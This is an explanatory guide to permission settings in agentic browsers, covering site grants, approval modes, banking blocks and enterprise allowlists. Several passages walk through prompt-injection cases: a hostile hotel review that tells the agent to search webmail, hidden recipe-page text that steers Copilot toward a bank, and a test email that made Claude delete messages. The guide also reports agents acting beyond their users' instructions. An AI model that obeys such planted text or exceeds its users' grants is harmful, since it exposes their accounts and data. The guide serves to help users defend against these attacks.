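However, the Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve" rather than manual mode. Claude checks each action for signs of prompt injection or data theft, blocks what it judges unsafe, and then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. According to Anthropic's guide, as of August 2026, the panel was available on the Max and Team plans and coming to Pro, so a growing share of subscribers get automatic approval unless they change the setting. The panel saves that change for later sessions.

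OpenAI's "Auto approve" setting reviews the address of a website the agent wants to open, while Claude's automatic mode reviews every action. Reviewing every action should catch more, because typing a bank balance into a public form is suspicious even on a reputable site, but it also uses up more of the subscriber's usage limit. Anthropic says that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check before release, but doesn't report in its guide how often they succeeded. It suggests returning to manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

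In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't ask for approval and no automatic check reviews its actions. Anthropic reserves this mode for tasks in which the user completely trusts every site, file and app involved, and few tasks on the open web can meet that standard.

On some websites, Claude needs the user's approval for every action. The user can allow one action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. Even if the user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", downloads, sensitive entries and authorizations still need approval. Anthropic separately lists actions that need permission in every mode, including sensitive entries, authorizations and changes to permission settings. Downloads aren't on that list, so a user who skips approvals may not be asked about them.

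Regardless of what the user has allowed, Claude refuses some actions, including making purchases, creating accounts, handling sensitive card or ID data, trading investments and permanently deleting emails or files. This limits the harm a careless grant can do, since even permanent access to a hotel's website doesn't let Claude pay for a room. The prohibited actions also include "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is much harder to guarantee. Claude can only refuse a hostile instruction on a page if it recognizes it as one, and a prompt injection works when Claude fails to do so.

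### In Chrome, Gemini chooses the sites

In Google's auto browse, Gemini proposes the sites, and Chrome is supposed to restrict it to those relevant to the task. The user does not approve hosts one by one. In the design that Parker describes, a separate gating function selects the relevant origins from those proposed, and the planning model cannot add an origin without the function's approval. The function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. In the full design, which the first version only partly implemented, Chrome would also hide embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements, so that their content never reaches the model.

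Users review a plan before clicking "Start Task" in auto browse, but Google tells them that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with those sites. Ordinary users don't appear to have a list of sites that auto browse may or may not visit. Google's help page describes a switch that turns browsing on or off and a list of sites where Gemini may sign in with a saved password. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* presents lists of allowed and blocked addresses as policies for administrators.

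Google's approach has a clear advantage over permanent grants because Chrome works out the relevant sites for each task. A permission given for a spring vacation shouldn't still be in force in the fall. But users cannot rule out a site in advance. For an open-ended request such as "sort out my appointments this month", Chrome may well include a patient portal. Gemini is meant to ask before it opens a site with highly sensitive health data, so the user can refuse. To keep Gemini out of the portal without relying on that prompt, the user has to log out of the portal or use it only in another browser.

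### Three hotels, a review site and a calendar

Suppose a user wants an agent to compare rooms at three hotels for a weekend, read recent guests' comments on a review site, and put the stay in a calendar. The user will pay for the room themselves. The request involves five websites, but one hotel shows its prices through an outside booking company, which adds a sixth host.

With the ChatGPT extension in Chrome, these grants would be reasonable:

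| Host (all invented except the calendar) | What the agent does there | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| www.harborhotel.example | Reads about rooms, enters dates | Current chat |
| www.oldmill.example | Reads about rooms, enters dates | Current chat |
| www.stationhotel.example | Follows the link to its prices | Current chat |
| reserve.roomdesk.example | Reads the Station Hotel's prices | Current chat, once the user has checked that the hotel really uses this company |
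| www.guestreviews.example | Reads reviews | Current chat, with the user logged out of the site |
| calendar.google.com | Adds one event | A new chat, and only for that chat |

None of these sites needs a permanent grant. Permanent grants would save someone who takes two such trips a year about a dozen clicks, but they would also let the agent open all six sites without asking during any unrelated task between trips.

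The user opens a separate chat for the calendar so that a hostile review isn't in the agent's history when it opens the calendar. In that chat, the agent needs only the hotel's name and address and the dates. The user can do the first part in the built-in browser, where there may be no logins, and switch to Chrome for the calendar.

A connected calendar app would remove the need for the sixth host. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" option, which makes ChatGPT ask before it reads from the app or changes anything, and an "Allow read actions" option, which lets it read without asking. "Always ask" is better for this task because the user sees the event before ChatGPT creates it. The user could also type the event in by hand, which would probably take less time than reading the prompts.

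The number of requests varies a great deal between products. Going by the vendors' descriptions, and assuming five actions on each host, the whole task would produce roughly these:

| Product and setting | Requests to the user |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension, default setting | 6, one for each host |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, "Always ask" | 6, plus the calendar's sign-in form and perhaps a request for Google's login host |
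| ChatGPT cloud browser, "Auto approve" | None for websites if all the addresses look safe, but the sign-in form remains |
| Claude, classic panel, manual | 2: a plan with five hosts, then the booking company |
| Claude, Cowork panel, manual | 6 with "Allow all for this website", 30 with "Allow this time only" |
| Claude, automatic | None if the safety check finds nothing wrong |
| Gemini auto browse | 2: the plan and the calendar event, plus any web forms that Chrome asks about |

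Thirty permission requests give the user the most control in theory, but few people will read the twenty-fifth as closely as the first. Claude's plan covers the same six hosts with two decisions, and the second draws attention to the only website the user hadn't mentioned.

Gemini and ChatGPT may handle the calendar event differently once the user has allowed the calendar's host. Google lists scheduling an event among the actions that Gemini aims to confirm. OpenAI's list for ChatGPT includes sending messages and deleting data, but not adding an entry to the user's own calendar, so ChatGPT may create the event without asking again. If the event invites a travel companion, ChatGPT should ask, because creating it also sends a message.

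### How grants fail and what the user sees

Attacks that use hostile text on an approved site are the hardest to notice, because the user has already allowed the agent to read that site. Suppose a review on the guest site contains instructions for the agent to open the user's webmail and look for a loyalty number. If the user has never allowed the webmail host, ChatGPT has to ask for access, and that request during a hotel comparison is a strong sign that something is wrong. The user should decline, stop the task and start again in a new chat.

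The attack may also stay on the site where it began. If the user is logged in to the review site, the agent could post there or change the user's profile without triggering a site prompt. The user would then have to spot the problem in the agent's list of steps or in the account itself. A biased recommendation, as in the apartment example, is even harder to catch because the agent has used only pages the user approved.

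A missing prompt can also reveal a grant that covers too much. If the user allows a calendar and the agent later opens the mailbox or shared documents without asking, the allowlist probably has an entry for the whole domain. Replacing it with an entry for the calendar's host fixes the problem. This matters most when the domain belongs to a hosting service. On github.io, for example, each subdomain can belong to a different person, so a grant for the whole domain would cover thousands of strangers' websites.

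Even access to only the right host may be too broad. docs.google.com serves both the user's own files and any document a stranger chooses to share. Narrowing the allowlist entry won't help there, so the user has to grant access for a shorter time.

Redirects take the browser from an approved host to another one. The Station Hotel's price button does this for an ordinary business reason, but a malicious link would look much the same to the user. With the default settings, the user sees a permission request that names an unfamiliar host. The end of a host name shows who controls it, so google.com.room-deals.example belongs to whoever owns room-deals.example, not to Google. If the name is still unclear, the user can open the hotel's site by hand and see where its button leads. Parker says that when a page in Chrome sends the browser to a new origin on its own, the same kind of model that reviews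 the agent's actions also checks that move. With "Always allow", nothing interrupts the redirect, and the user can see it only in the address bar.

A permanent site grant can cause harm during a later, unrelated task. Suppose a user permanently allows the agent to access their webmail site in March to find one receipt. If a hotel review contains hostile instructions to open the mailbox in June, the browser won't ask for permission, and the user won't get the warning that would have exposed the attack. The risk is greater if the user is still logged in from March, because the agent can then read the mail as well as open the site.

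ChatGPT can also bypass site rules through its Computer Use feature, which operates desktop apps, including browsers. Digital Matters reports that, according to OpenAI, browser site policies do not apply when ChatGPT controls a browser this way instead of through the extension. The warning concerns administrators' rules, but a user's own site list may well have the same gap. Allowing Chrome as an app could give ChatGPT access to every site open in it. Tasks run through the extension appear in their own tab group in Chrome, so a missing tab group suggests that ChatGPT is using another route. Anyone who relies on a blocklist should keep Chrome off the list of always-allowed apps.

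### When to make a grant permanent, and how to take it back

A permanent grant is reasonable for a site that the agent uses about once a week, where strangers can't post text that the agent will read, and where the agent can't do anything in the user's account that would be hard to undo. A company's internal sales dashboard often qualifies, provided the account can only view figures. So does a railway timetable that the user reads without logging in. If a site doesn't meet all three conditions, a grant for the current chat is safer.

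Webmail fails because it consists largely of other people's text and a sent message cannot be taken back. It is probably also the site where people most want to stop being asked for permission. A bank does fairly well on the first count, since outsiders control little of its text beyond payment references, but a transfer may be impossible to reverse. Shared documents, forums, social networks and most shops with a saved card also fail.

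The rule is stricter than the vendors' advice. Anthropic recommends "Always allow" only for sites the user completely trusts, but a trustworthy company can run a site where anyone can post.

Permanent grants need an occasional review, perhaps once a month and after any task that involved many new sites. Each product keeps them in a different place:

- **ChatGPT extension in Chrome:** OpenAI puts them in the desktop app under Settings > Computer use, behind the Manage button next to Chrome. The always-allowed apps are under Computer use as well.
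- **ChatGPT's built-in browser:** the site permissions are in the desktop app under Settings > Browser.
- **ChatGPT cloud browser:** both the general rule and the choices for individual sites are under Settings > Cloud browser.
- **Claude in Chrome:** click the extension's icon, then the three dots in the side panel, then "Extension settings". The Permissions page lists "Your approved sites", lets the user revoke them and keeps a history of permissions.
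- **Gemini in Chrome:** there are no browsing grants to revoke, but Google Password Manager's settings list the sites where "Gemini can sign in for you". Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini has visited with an icon, so the user can at least see where it went.

Users can look at the approved list to see what the agent may do next, and at the history to help work out what it has already done. An unfamiliar host in Chrome's history or in Claude's record of permissions is worth checking against that day's task.

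Revoking a grant does not log the agent out, so it can use a stored login again as soon as somebody approves the next request. If the user clears only the cookie, a permanent grant may still let the agent open the site and read its public pages without asking. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a user who has finished with an account for good can be thorough by removing the grant, clearing the site's data and then adding a block, so that a hurried click on "Allow" months later can't undo the first two steps.

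## Default blocks and extra checks on banking, adult and other categories

Site grants record the user's decision about each website. For a few kinds of site, the vendor decides part of this in advance. Its agent may refuse to open these sites, ask permission first, or ask the user to watch while it works on them.

### Refusing, asking and watching

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, can click and type on web pages for some subscribers in the United States. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes an attack in which a user asks Copilot to order the ingredients on a recipe page, and hidden text on the page directs Copilot to another site to collect sensitive information. That site could be the user's bank.

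Suppose an attack tries to make an agent open the user's bank during a grocery order. If the product blocks banking sites, the attack fails even when nobody is at the computer. If it requires approval first, the user sees a request to open their bank, which should look wrong to anyone who reads it. If it requires the user to watch, it prompts them to return to the screen, where they see a bank instead of a shop.

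The differences are larger when the user wants the agent in the account. Suppose the user sends it to look up a payment, and the reference line written by the sender contains hostile text. A refusal would have prevented both the attack and the task. Asking first no longer helps, because the user has already agreed. Watching can still help if the user spots a wrong click and stops the agent in time, but it can't undo what the agent has already read.

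Watching is also hard to enforce. Atlas paused on financial sites unless the user was watching, but a browser can only check for signs of attention, such as whether the tab is in front. Copilot asks the user to monitor its work or take control on "higher-risk sites like banking or email", but Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot stops if the user looks away. For a short job such as finding one payment, watching the agent takes about as long as doing the job by hand.

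### Which products restrict which categories

A dash in this table means only that the vendor's description names no rule for that category, since vendors mostly give examples of restricted sites rather than complete lists. The product's ordinary site permissions still apply. The Chrome entries follow Google's account of its safeguards, as reported in 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections*.

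| Product | Adult | Pirated content | Gambling | Banking and finance | Medical | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Refuses | Refuses | – | Asks first | – | – |
| Copilot in Edge | Refuses | – | Refuses | Asks the user to watch or take over | – | Asks the user to watch or take over |
| Gemini in Chrome | – | – | – | Asks first | Asks first | – |
| ChatGPT Atlas (retired August 9, 2026) | – | – | – | Paused unless the user was watching | – | – |

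OpenAI's current browsers ask about each new site by default, whatever its category. Anthropic gives Claude's built-in browser the same safeguards as the Claude extension for Chrome.

Category rules interact with the user's other settings. Edge has three levels of site permission. At "Balanced", which Microsoft recommends, Copilot works on popular, commonly trusted websites without asking and requests approval for unfamiliar ones. A national bank or a big webmail service may well count as popular, so the request to watch would be the only interruption. At "Strict", Copilot asks before working on any site. Users can also add their bank to a personal blocklist under Settings > Copilot and AI > Browse with Copilot.

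Claude may not ask before opening a financial site if the user has chosen "Skip all approvals", because opening a bank's website isn't on Anthropic's list of actions that need permission in every mode.

The vendors warn against many uses that their category rules don't cover. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data or use sites that hold other people's personal information. Of these, only financial sites have a category rule. Claude can use a patient portal like any ordinary site unless the user or an administrator restricts it. Microsoft also warns people to keep medical records away from Copilot but names no rule for medical sites.

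### How financial sites went from blocked to ask-first in Claude

Anthropic began with a stricter policy. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a test with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and said the company had blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. GitHub user thedavidyoungblood saved a copy of Anthropic's help pages, dating from February 2026 at the latest, in *CLAUDE-in-CHROME_MONOfile_LLMs-txt_CopyPasta_DOCS.md*. That copy specifically lists banking, investment and trading platforms, and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked.

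As of late November 2026, Anthropic's safety guide lists only adult and pirated content as blocked, and says Claude asks for permission before accessing financial sites. But at the start of that month, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the blocked categories.

The safety guide is almost certainly right. The troubleshooting page's list matches the one in the February copy word for word, so Anthropic probably updated the rest of the page and missed that line. travis.media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026), a blog post from July, also supports the newer rule, reporting that users had to grant access explicitly before Claude would use a financial site. Users can check this by logging out of their bank and asking Claude to open the bank's public home page.

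These sources place the change between roughly February and July 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced it. *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) has no entry for it up to December 2025, and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) gives neither a date nor a reason for it. The August post attributes the wider release to better defenses against prompt injection, and confidence in those defenses may also explain the looser rule on banks.

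Over the same period, Anthropic tightened its rule on purchases and financial transactions. In the February copy, Claude could make them if the user approved each one, but by August Anthropic had prohibited both. Claude could by then open banking websites, which had been blocked in February. It looks as if Anthropic moved its main financial safeguard from blocking sites to prohibiting actions, although the company hasn't described it that way.

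The newer arrangement bans payments at every shop without needing a list of websites, but it protects the bank account itself less than a site block does. A site block keeps the agent away from the balance, the account number and the transfer form. A ban on transfers still lets the agent read the balance and account number, and it only works if Claude or its safety check recognizes a click as part of a payment.

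### How a list misses a bank

Chrome's check for sensitive sites is deterministic. The software looks up the site in a list, so hostile text on a page can't change the result. For any site on the list, this is more dependable than a model's judgment. Google promises less for purchases and messages, where the agent "will try to pause", according to 9to5Google.

Google and Anthropic describe what their lists contain, but not how they compile them. Companies that sell web filters to schools and offices generally start with well-known sites, use software to sort new ones by their text and links, and fix mistakes when customers report them. Anthropic also asks its users to report mistakes, and says it has probably missed some sites in its categories.

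Well-known banks are easy to list, but other financial sites are harder to classify. A small credit union may run its online banking on a software supplier's domain, under a name that appears nowhere in its advertising. New payment apps launch before anyone has classified them. Some sites belong to two categories, such as the site of a supermarket that issues a credit card, or a payroll portal where employees can change which account receives their wages. Tax software holds nearly as much financial information as a bank, but whether it counts as a "financial site" depends on the vendor's definition.

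The vendor also has to decide how broad to make the list. If it blocks too many sites, users can't get a mortgage rate from a bank's public page. Answering an unnecessary question takes only a click, so an ask-first list can include borderline sites that a blocklist would leave out. Anthropic's change may therefore let it cover more financial sites than before, though the company hasn't said whether it does.

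The more financial accounts a person has, the more likely a list of financial sites is to miss at least one. Suppose a list covers 90% of financial sites, and a user has a bank, a credit union, a brokerage, a pension provider and a payment app. If the list covers or misses each one independently, the chance that at least one account gets no extra check is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To cover all five with 95% probability, the list would have to include about 99% of financial sites. The 90% is only an illustration, since the vendors don't publish their coverage.

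In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. Someone who uses only national institutions will probably find all of them on the list, while someone with accounts at three small credit unions may find that all three are missing. If each account still has a 90% chance of being on the list, the chance that all of a user's accounts are on it can range from 50%, if no user has more than one miss, to 90%, if the misses always fall on the same users.

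The user gets no warning when a site is missing from the product's list. They see a question at their main bank, reasonably conclude that the product protects banks, and never learn that it treats their pension provider like any other website. The user can test this in a few minutes by logging out of each account, asking the agent to open its login page, and noting which pages prompt the question. In Edge or ChatGPT's cloud browser, they can then block the sites that didn't prompt it. In Claude and Gemini, it's simpler to keep those accounts in a browser the agent doesn't use.

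### Why the refusals protect few accounts

Users don't keep valuable accounts in most of the site categories that agents refuse outright. Most people have much less to lose from an agent opening their account on an adult site than from one opening their brokerage account. Vendors have other reasons to refuse these sites. Microsoft explains that sites with offensive content don't align with Copilot's policies, and a company whose agent fetched pirated films could face copyright complaints from the studios.

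Anthropic describes its two blocked categories as high-risk and says it blocks them for the user's safety. This reason has some merit, particularly for piracy sites, which are known for deceptive download buttons and malicious advertisements. But blocking piracy sites does not stop hostile text from arriving in a hotel review or an email.

Gambling belongs to both groups. A vendor may refuse it because of the law or its own content policy, and a betting account also holds money that an agent could lose in seconds. Edge is the only product in the table that lists gambling by name.

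A list of blocked categories can therefore make a product look more protective than it is. Claude's two refusals would probably never affect a user who visits neither kind of site, and they don't stop Claude from using the websites of that person's bank, doctor or employer.

### Why agents can usually open email

If categories are restricted according to the risk to users' accounts, email should come before banking. Many shops and social networks will email a password-reset link to an account's address when anyone requests one. A hijacked agent with access to the mailbox could request the link, open it and choose a new password, which would let it into an account that the browser had never been signed in to. Banks usually require more than a link, often a code sent to a phone, but many other services don't.

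Among the products compared here, only Edge names email as a category needing special care, and it asks the user to watch or take over. Google mainly handles email by having Gemini try to confirm before it sends a message. This helps against a forged email but doesn't stop the agent from reading a password reset link. Claude's rule on sensitive information is more useful, since typing a new password ought to trigger a request for permission.

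Vendors probably leave email open because people want the agent to handle it. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it listed drafting email responses among its own early uses, and a month later it taught Claude to navigate Gmail. It already knew the danger, because a malicious email in one of its pilot tests had made Claude delete the user's messages. A product that refused to open email would lose many customers, and one that asked permission every time would annoy people who use it for email daily.

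Users can reduce the risk by setting up a second email address for account recovery, moving their important accounts to it, and signing in to it only in a browser the agent doesn't use. The agent can then answer messages in the everyday mailbox without being able to collect reset links for those accounts.

### Websites that turn agents away

A website can also set its own restrictions, whatever the agent's vendor allows. Amazon blocks Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, from shopping on its site, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026). eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that buy on a user's behalf unless eBay has given permission. Since September 15, new websites that use Cloudflare have blocked agents by default on pages that show ads, although the owners can change this.

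Some blocks are accidental, though to the user they look the same as a ban. Walmart works with Meta, but its human-verification checks have stopped Muse, and Zillow admits that its anti-scraping defenses sometimes catch agents it permits.

The banks went further in October 2026. Some customers had given AI agents their usernames and passwords, and within about ten days several large financial firms announced or confirmed limits. The National Law Review (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describe most of these positions:

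| Firm | Position on outside agents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, October 13 | Won't let them act inside customer accounts | Read-only data, such as balances, through providers such as Plaid |
| Bank of America, October 14 | Limits their access to consumer deposits while it settles who is liable for payments | Reading balances through authorized connections |
| Citigroup, October 16 | Won't let them log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
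| Charles Schwab, October 16 | Blocks unauthorized agents | Plans connections for checking balances and doing research, but not for moving money |
| Morgan Stanley, reported October 22 | Blocks them from its platforms | No details reported |
| Wells Fargo, terms effective November 24 | Allows them at the customer's own risk, and may limit or end their access | Use of an agent, under those terms |

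Under its new terms, Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor what the agent does. The terms don't block agents outright, though some reports list Wells Fargo among the banks that block them.

In read-only access, the customer authorizes a company such as Plaid to retrieve bank data and pass it to an app. An agent connected this way can total a month's spending or notice a fee, but it can't pay a bill. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so that limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets. Read-only access still leaves privacy risks, because a hijacked agent could send the balances to somebody else.

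### Whether the bans reach a browser on the customer's computer

The banks are mainly concerned with services that log in with a customer's password. An agentic browser that works in the customer's open session may never handle the password. JPMorgan's rule against third parties that obtain credentials may not cover such a browser, but its refusal to let outside agents act in accounts seems to. Citigroup's wording is clearer because it also bars agents from making transactions directly on its platforms.

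Enforcing the rule is harder than writing it. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using a customer's credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. But the bank has much less evidence of an agent when it runs on the customer's own machine, in a session the customer opened. The browser's vendor always knows that an agent is acting but may not recognize the site as a bank, while the bank may not recognize the agent. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would notify companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, but it would help only with agents whose developers adopt it.

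From January 1, 2027, JPMorgan's digital agreement will treat everything an agent does as authorized by the customer who gave it access. Wells Fargo's terms already do this for transactions. Someone who clicks "Allow" when Claude asks about their bank may therefore be accepting the loss if something goes wrong, and they would have to read the bank's agreement to find out. Such terms may not always hold up. IBTimes UK notes that responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the contract and the law.

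### Security and the fight over deposits

The banks have a good security argument. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't tell the agent's actions from the customer's, set a lower limit for the agent or keep a separate record of what it did. The National Law Review adds that such access defeats multi-factor authentication, which is meant to establish that the customer is present. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, called shared logins and screen scraping "not secure". Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, said "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", as quoted in Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

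There is little evidence of actual harm. Axios reported that some agents appeared to act beyond their users' instructions and that some had contacted bank call centers. But IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, counted 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week, a very small number for a large brokerage. The precaution can still be reasonable, since a bank would want to act before the first large theft.

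The commercial explanation is that banks profit from paying little interest on deposits, and agents could threaten that profit. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, warned that agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. According to The Paypers, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. US lenders have themselves raised the movement of idle deposits with regulators, so the evidence for a commercial motive doesn't come only from their critics.

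The banks are also building their own tools. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing a cash-sweeping service called Smart Cash and that Schwab is rolling out an assistant named Charley. Customers might fairly ask why only the bank's software should be allowed to move their idle cash, and the banks can answer that they control their own software and can trace what it does.

A similar argument predates today's agents. In 2019, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* described Cushion, a startup whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts and disputed fees. It had won almost $1 million in refunds when a large bank threatened to block it. The bank, which had a real security concern but also an interest in keeping the fees, wanted Cushion to go through an approved intermediary. The founder feared that this would stop the chatbot from fighting fees.

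Continued read-only access doesn't show whether security or competition matters more to the banks, because an agent that can't move money can't steal it or take it to a competitor. A better test would be whether banks allow payments through a controlled channel, in which an outside agent had its own identity, a spending limit and a permission the customer could revoke. This would answer most of the security objections but leave the banks exposed to competition for deposits. JPMorgan has given no timeline for direct access by agents, and the connections Schwab is planning won't allow agents to move money.

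Federal rules may affect whether banks give AI agents access to customers' account data. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share account data, without charging fees, with third parties their customers had authorized. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a proposed revision to the White House for review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. The definition of a representative could determine whether an outside AI agent qualifies.

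## Allowlists and blocklists set by an organization

An employer that manages its staff's browsers can limit an agent through the browser or the agent's own settings. Unlike a bank that wants to block an agent from its site, the employer doesn't have to detect the agent first. The administrator writes a list of sites once, and it applies to a whole department, including employees who would approve any request.

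The lists look similar across products but follow different rules. In Microsoft Edge, an entry for a company's main domain also covers every subdomain, while in Chrome's usual format it covers only that host. Before copying a list from one product to another, an administrator should check what the agent can open when no list exists, how much of a domain an entry covers, which list takes precedence and whether employees can override it.

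### One list for Claude's two browsers

Owners on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans manage site access under Organization settings > Claude in Chrome. Anthropic turns the extension on by default for both plans, unless an Enterprise organization has already disabled it. If an owner has never opened that page, the only limits on colleagues' use of the extension may be their own site grants and Anthropic's default blocked categories.

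For organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, the extension is instead off by default. Claude can't open any site through it until an Owner turns it on. Anthropic doesn't promise that sites will stay blocked after that, so a hospital should have its allowlist ready before turning the extension on.

The hospital should also check the browser built into the Claude Desktop app, which Cowork can use without the extension. This browser has its own switch under Organization settings > Cowork and is on by default on Enterprise plans. Anthropic's administrator guide mentions no HIPAA exception for it. Claude in Chrome doesn't support zero data retention, in which the vendor keeps no copy of prompts and responses, so it's unsuitable for work where a contract requires that.

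The same allowlist and blocklist apply to the extension and the built-in browser. The blocklist overrides all other settings, including any permissions employees have granted. The guide doesn't specify a pattern syntax, so it's safest to enter full host names and test whether each one also covers its subdomains.

The administrator also has to make sure the list applies to everyone it should. Enterprise organizations with custom roles can grant or withhold Claude in Chrome for each role, separately from Cowork. The Chrome policy forceLoginOrgUUID limits which organization the extension can be used with. Without it, an employee could presumably avoid the company's list by signing in with a personal Claude account.

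### Edge starts with nothing allowed

Microsoft has been slow to release its agent for workplaces. SiliconANGLE's *Copilot Mode makes Edge for Business into an enterprise-ready agentic browser* (2025) reported a private preview in November 2025 and a broader rollout planned for February. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview in May instead, and in October Microsoft still called the agent a limited preview that organizations had to opt in to. Users need a Microsoft 365 Copilot license, and organizations in the European Economic Area can't take part.

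The main switch is a policy called AllowBrowsingWithCopilot, which needs Edge 148 or later on Windows or macOS. Administrators can use it to force the feature on or off, or to recommend a setting that users can change. If the policy isn't configured, the feature is off, but users can turn it on.

Even with the switch on, Copilot can browse only the domains in a second policy, BrowsingWithCopilotAllowList. If that list is empty, the feature doesn't work, which is a good default because an administrator may forget to write one. A third policy, BrowsingWithCopilotBlockList, makes exceptions to the allowlist. Employees can't edit the blocklist, but Edge Settings > Copilot and AI shows them which sites Copilot may browse.

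Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* explains the syntax for entries, which can specify a scheme, a subdomain or a port. An entry for contoso.net also covers its subdomains without a wildcard, and an asterisk alone in the allowlist allows every site. Edge ignores anything after the host and port, so an entry for one page or folder covers the whole site.

The same page gives two precedence rules that can conflict. The most specific match decides, but the blocklist also takes precedence over the allowlist. If an administrator blocks contoso.net and allows invoices.contoso.net, Copilot can open the invoicing site under the first rule but not under the second. The blocklist probably takes precedence only when two entries are equally specific, though Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* says that it always does. Administrators can avoid the ambiguity by not relying on allowlist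 entries for parts of a blocked site.

Microsoft also offers a list of domains commonly used at work. An administrator can add the whole list with one setting, "Allow Copilot to browse commonly used sites for work", and can use the blocklist to remove individual sites. The list saves typing, but sites that are common at work may well include webmail and shared documents, so a team that needs only two websites is better off without it. Microsoft publishes the list, so the administrator can check it for payroll and email services before turning it on.

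### Chrome, and Comet through Chrome's policies

Google has three policies for auto browse in Chrome: an overall setting (GeminiActOnWebSettings), an allowlist (GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs) and a blocklist (GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs). Google's pages conflict on whether organizations can use the feature yet. According to the *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*, auto browse reached some non-enterprise users in Chrome 144. In May 2026, Google's help page for administrators listed it as unavailable to managed users. But on its Cloud site, Google says organizations can now turn it on by policy for eligible Workspace users.

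The help page may be out of date. An administrator can find out by looking for the setting in the Admin console. It makes sense to configure the policies even if the feature hasn't arrived, so that it doesn't start with a default the organization didn't choose. The help page lists the three policies but not their defaults or order of precedence. Administrators can check those in each policy's entry in Google's policy list, along with whether users can change the setting, and then test the result.

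Many Chrome policies share a URL syntax, described in Google's *Enterprise policy URL pattern format*. A plain domain matches only that exact host. Adding `[*.]` in front, with no dot after the bracket, extends the match to all subdomains. The auto browse lists probably use this format too, but the administrator should confirm this by testing an address on a subdomain.

An organization can also set Chrome policies for user accounts or for enrolled browsers. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that account policies apply wherever the employee signs in to Chrome with that account. Browser policies apply on the enrolled computer even if nobody signs in. If the company sets policies only for accounts, they don't apply when an employee opens a personal Chrome profile on a work laptop.

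Comet accepts Chrome's policies through mobile device management, the software companies use to push settings to their computers. Perplexity's *Comet policies and controls* tells administrators to replace com.google.Chrome with ai.perplexity.comet in their existing Chrome configuration. The policies include Chrome's general lists of blocked and allowed addresses. Unlike the lists for Claude and Copilot, these block the employee as well as the agent. That may be acceptable for payroll, since staff can use another browser for it.

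### Invoices and suppliers, but not payroll

Suppose a company called Northfield wants its accounts team to use an agent to match invoices to orders. The team needs the company's invoicing site and one supplier's portal. Payroll runs on another host in the company's domain, and the agent must never open it.

| List | Entries in Edge | Entries in Chrome's usual format |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | `invoices.northfield.example` and `portal.brightsupply.example` | The same |
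| Blocked | `payroll.northfield.example` | `[*.]payroll.northfield.example` |

In Claude, the administrator would enter the same three full host names. In Edge, the curated list stays off.

Since payroll isn't on the allowlist, the agent couldn't open it even without the block. The block is there in case somebody later widens the allowlist without considering payroll. It works under either reading of Edge's precedence rules because no allowed entry is more specific than the block.

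The administrator then tests five addresses. The last column shows what Edge would do if the administrator had allowed the whole company domain, northfield.example, instead of the invoicing host.

| Test address | Edge, narrow list | Chrome's usual format, narrow list | Edge, whole company domain allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoices.northfield.example/2026/1184 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| portal.brightsupply.example/orders | Opens | Opens | Opens |
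| payroll.northfield.example | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| people.northfield.example/payslips | Refused | Refused | Opens |
| archive.invoices.northfield.example | Opens | Refused | Opens |

Allowing the whole domain gives the agent access to more than the invoicing site. It can also open the staff portal, where the payslips are, the company's webmail, its document store and any other subdomain the IT department adds later. Without the blocklist entry, it could open payroll too. The mistake is easy to make because the entry is short, the invoicing site works and the payroll test passes.

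In Chrome's usual format, the same entry matches only northfield.example, so the agent can't open the invoicing site. Adding `[*.]` fixes this but allows every subdomain, which is the same problem as in Edge.

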